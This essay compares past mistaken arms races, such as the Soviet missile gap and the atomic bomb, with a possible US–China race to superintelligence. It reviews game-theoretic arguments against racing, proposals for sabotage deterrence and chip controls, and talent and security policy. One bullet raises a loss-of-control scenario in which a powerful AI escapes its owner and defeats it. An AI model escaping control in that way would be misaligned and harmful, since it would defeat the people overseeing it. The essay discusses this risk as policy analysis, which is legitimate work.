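The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. According to a CIA history (1975), American intelligence concluded that the missile programme had "an extremely high priority". If the Soviets soon had hundreds of ICBMs, they might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and so escape retaliation.

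The forecasts varied widely. In late 1957 the Air Force expected 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists each agency's 1960 forecasts for mid-1961. The table compares those forecasts with later estimates.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
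|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| June 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| Known now | Historians | 4 |

The June figure comes from a memorandum and the September one from the *National Intelligence Estimate*, both published by the US State Department. The final figure is from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Official American intelligence estimates in 1961 were still several times too high, although people often say that American intelligence found exactly four missiles that year.

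During the years of the supposed missile gap, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy in a secretly recorded conversation that the gap was a myth that had done great harm. Kennedy had helped spread the myth by attacking the previous government for falling behind.

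As early as April 1960, an expert group reported that it could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site. According to a history published by the US Department of Defense, officials responded by setting up a permanent group to examine every site the Air Force suspected. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate of Soviet missiles by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". In late 1961, spies, intercepted messages and photographs confirmed that the estimates had been too high.

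The September 1961 estimate that cut the number of Soviet ICBMs also found strong support for the existing figures on medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe. The Soviet Union was building many missiles, but few of them could hit the United States.

### Did mistaken races make the world more dangerous?

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) argues that with both the atomic bomb and ICBMs, some of the cleverest people of their generation thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy when they weren't. He concludes that the main effect was to speed up the bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. One of those people, Daniel Ellsberg, worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s and was so sure war was coming that he didn't join its generous pension plan. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been countering "an illusory threat" and had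 made the world less safe.

Belfield's critics mostly accept that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, but reply that the scientists of 1939 had to choose without knowing this, and that failing to race against a serious German project would have been far worse than racing needlessly. Suppose a needless race does one unit of harm and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb does 20. If racing would prevent the monopoly, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a serious German project is above 1 in 20. In 1939 a well-informed physicist could easily have put that chance at 1 in 2. Ord also thinks racing was reasonable, and Belfield himself calls the early decisions defensible.

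By late 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, so the same reasoning no longer supported the project. Yet Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason. The missile build-up also continued after 1961, and the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. People who join a project out of fear tend to stay after the reason for it has gone, and the project acquires other purposes, such as defeating Japan. This is Belfield's best point, because it doesn't depend on hindsight.

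Racing can also help the rival. Ord thinks signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly, and Soviet spies later took a great deal of information from Los Alamos. The calculation above leaves out both effects, so the true threshold for racing was somewhat higher than 1 in 20.

Other critics object that Belfield chose two cases that suit his conclusion. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. The Soviets then tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953, only a year after the first American hydrogen bomb. Anyone who had dismissed that race as imaginary would have been badly wrong. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, and that he would like somebody to study whether governments more often race by mistake or fail to race by mistake. Nobody seems to have settled this, though Biopreparat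 was partly a mistake of the first kind, because it responded in part to an American germ programme that no longer existed.

#### Would the bomb have come a decade later?

Belfield's estimate of a decade's delay is possible but probably too high. No other major power attempted a crash programme during the war, and the United States would have found it hard to justify one in peacetime. But it would soon have had a new reason in the Cold War. If the United States had committed itself fully in mid-1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, it would have tested a bomb in spring 1951 at the wartime pace of 34 months, or in early 1954 at half that pace. That is a delay of six to nine years.

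The Soviet Union might have been the first to build a bomb. It tested one in 1949, and spies had saved it one or two years, so without them it might have built one by 1951. It would probably have taken longer, though, because Stalin greatly expanded the programme only after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible. Britain, which had wanted a bomb since 1941, might have tested one around the same time. Boaz Barak, in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, also guesses that the delay would have been "several years" and expects that several countries would then have built bombs.

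Belfield suggests that international control might have been easier if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. With a delay of six to nine years, the odds that Stalin would still have been alive are roughly even. If he had gotten the first bomb, the world might have been more dangerous than the one the scientists created.

Missiles are a weaker example. The United States gave its Atlas missile top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the first one entered service in September 1959. Fear of a missile gap probably affected how many ICBMs the country built more than when it got them.

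### The race to superintelligence

Belfield worried that fear of a Chinese project would lead the United States to rush towards AI of human-level generality. He suggested checking whether a rival project is real by tracking whether leading researchers stop publishing, how much a government spends, and where the computing power is. By these tests, the evidence in late 2026 points to commercial competition more than a Chinese Manhattan Project. Chinese companies still publish many of their methods and models, and they invest 15–20% as much as American ones. But a secret project could exist alongside the public ones, and officials were considering a large state plan for data centres.

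Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions:

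- **War.** If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The attack might be limited to hacking or to strikes on data centres, but it could escalate.
- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to make it safe.
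- **Tyranny at home.** Whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory might end American democracy.

They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. If q is the chance that the other country will hold back, then holding back is the better choice when

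10q > 2q + 1(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Countries would therefore need only weak evidence of each other's restraint, such as satellite pictures showing no enormous new data centres.

The result depends heavily on what a country would gain by racing alone. If that is worth 9 points instead of 2, each side needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will hold back before it does the same. If it is worth 12, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. Katzke and Futerman keep the figure low because a lone winner still risks war, losing control of its AI, and tyranny.

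But they assume that governments mainly want to survive, which people who fear evil regimes doubt. A ruler who wants to conquer others, and doesn't mind tyranny at home because he would hold the power, might value winning alone at 12 or more. Their argument therefore applies better to a cautious rival than to the kind of government that makes people want to race. Whether it applies to China depends on what its leaders want, which is disputed.

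Katzke and Futerman's plan for checking compliance has also become harder to carry out. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but companies now train their most advanced models in the same kind of data centres that serve paying customers. The compute needed for a given capability is also falling fast, and they acknowledge that more efficient training would make an agreement harder to police.

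#### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks an arms-control treaty would fail because a few months' lead could be decisive, so each side would be tempted to break it in secret. He wants democracies to keep a lead of about two years. That would let them pause for six months at a dangerous moment, which they couldn't do with a two-month lead. Once it was clear they would win, they could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

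This is a good answer to the worry that racing leaves no time for safety, but only if the lead exists. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind an American one with the same score. Extending that lead to two years would take much tighter security and chip controls, and China would see it happening. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike first. If a two-year lead would be decisive, China would have strong reason to act before the US reached it, as Katzke and Futerman predict.

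### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang now runs AI at Meta. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the system would endanger it whether or not the rival kept control. Each would sabotage the other's project, so neither would try to build one. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that has restrained nuclear powers.

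A government would begin by spying on the rival's project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and later openly attack the cooling systems or power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical because data centres above ground can't withstand the fastest missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. They want governments to build data centres far from cities and agree in advance on which projects count as threatening.

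Nuclear history gives only mixed support to the claim that great powers would act this way. The Soviet Union put up with an American monopoly on the bomb for four years. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but didn't. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Governments may be more willing to attack a weak country's project than a nuclear power's.

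Secret sabotage also fits badly with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which helps hide an attack. But if a run fails by chance, the developer may suspect sabotage and retaliate. Deterrence also needs a clear line that nobody may cross. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI that improves a little each month may never give a rival an obvious moment to act.

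Unlike a treaty, the proposal doesn't require an evil regime to be trustworthy, only to fear losing its project. But the regime could make the same threats against democracies, so this kind of deterrence can achieve a stalemate at most.

### Matching the policy to the bottleneck

Governments have less drastic options, and the best one depends on what the regime lacks. If it has few researchers, other countries should offer them jobs and let them stay. If it lacks chips, other countries should restrict its access to them. If it depends on copying foreign work, they should protect their laboratories, though this can't stop it from using models that companies publish.

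For China, chips currently matter more than researchers. If the estimates from MiniMax's and Z.ai's budgets apply to losses as well as gains, hiring away a tenth of those companies' staff would reduce their research effort by about 2.5–3%, while a tenth less compute would reduce it by about 7%. Losing their best people would hurt more than this average suggests, and the country that hired them would benefit. Recruiting engineers might hinder Russia more, because fewer people there could train a large model. For North Korea, stopping chip smuggling would matter more than recruiting researchers, because the country depends so little on its own.

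Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence and would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. A chip could also estimate roughly which country it was in from how long signals took to reach it from known places, and shut down if it wasn't allowed there. They admit some smuggling would continue.

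The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. In November 2026 the government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia hardware abroad. If compute is China's main shortage, allowing the H200 sales mattered more than almost anything the government could do about visas.

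The United States has mostly made it harder to recruit foreign talent. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that his administration had made it more difficult for companies to hire foreign researchers while China was making recruitment a national priority. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend a separate and reliable immigration route for AI scientists. They cite a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported serious immigration difficulties, and many said this made them more likely to leave.

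### Scientists as suspects

Policies on talent and security can conflict. A Chinese researcher at an American company might pass on secrets, perhaps under pressure from officials during a visit home. But Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who think removing them all wouldn't keep out a determined superpower. It would also send much of that talent abroad.

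Even a good screening system would flag many innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 10,000 foreign researchers are spies, and that screening catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 500 innocent researchers, or more than 60 for every spy caught. Screening might still be worthwhile if one spy could give away a whole model, but only if investigators cleared the innocent quickly and didn't drive them out.

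Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. A ban on Soviet citizens would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass or the physicist Theodore Hall, who all spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship, and Greenglass and Hall were Americans.

The standard cautionary example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer who came to the United States in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany, where he questioned Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year the government withdrew his security clearance because the FBI suspected he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for two weeks and then kept him under close watch for five years. They let him leave in 1955,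 during negotiations over Americans held in China.

Qian then led China's missile programme. China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former US secretary of the navy, called the treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union gave it rockets and engineers until 1960. He might also have gone home eventually even if the FBI had left him alone. But the American decision to send him to China is hard to defend whether or not he was loyal. If he was, the United States lost one of its best rocket engineers, and if he wasn't, it sent an expert to the government it suspected him of serving. Officials hoped that a five-year delay would make his knowledge obsolete. The same delay would make an AI researcher's knowledge even more outdated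 today, but much of what China gained from Qian was his ability to organise a programme and train other engineers, which had not gone out of date.
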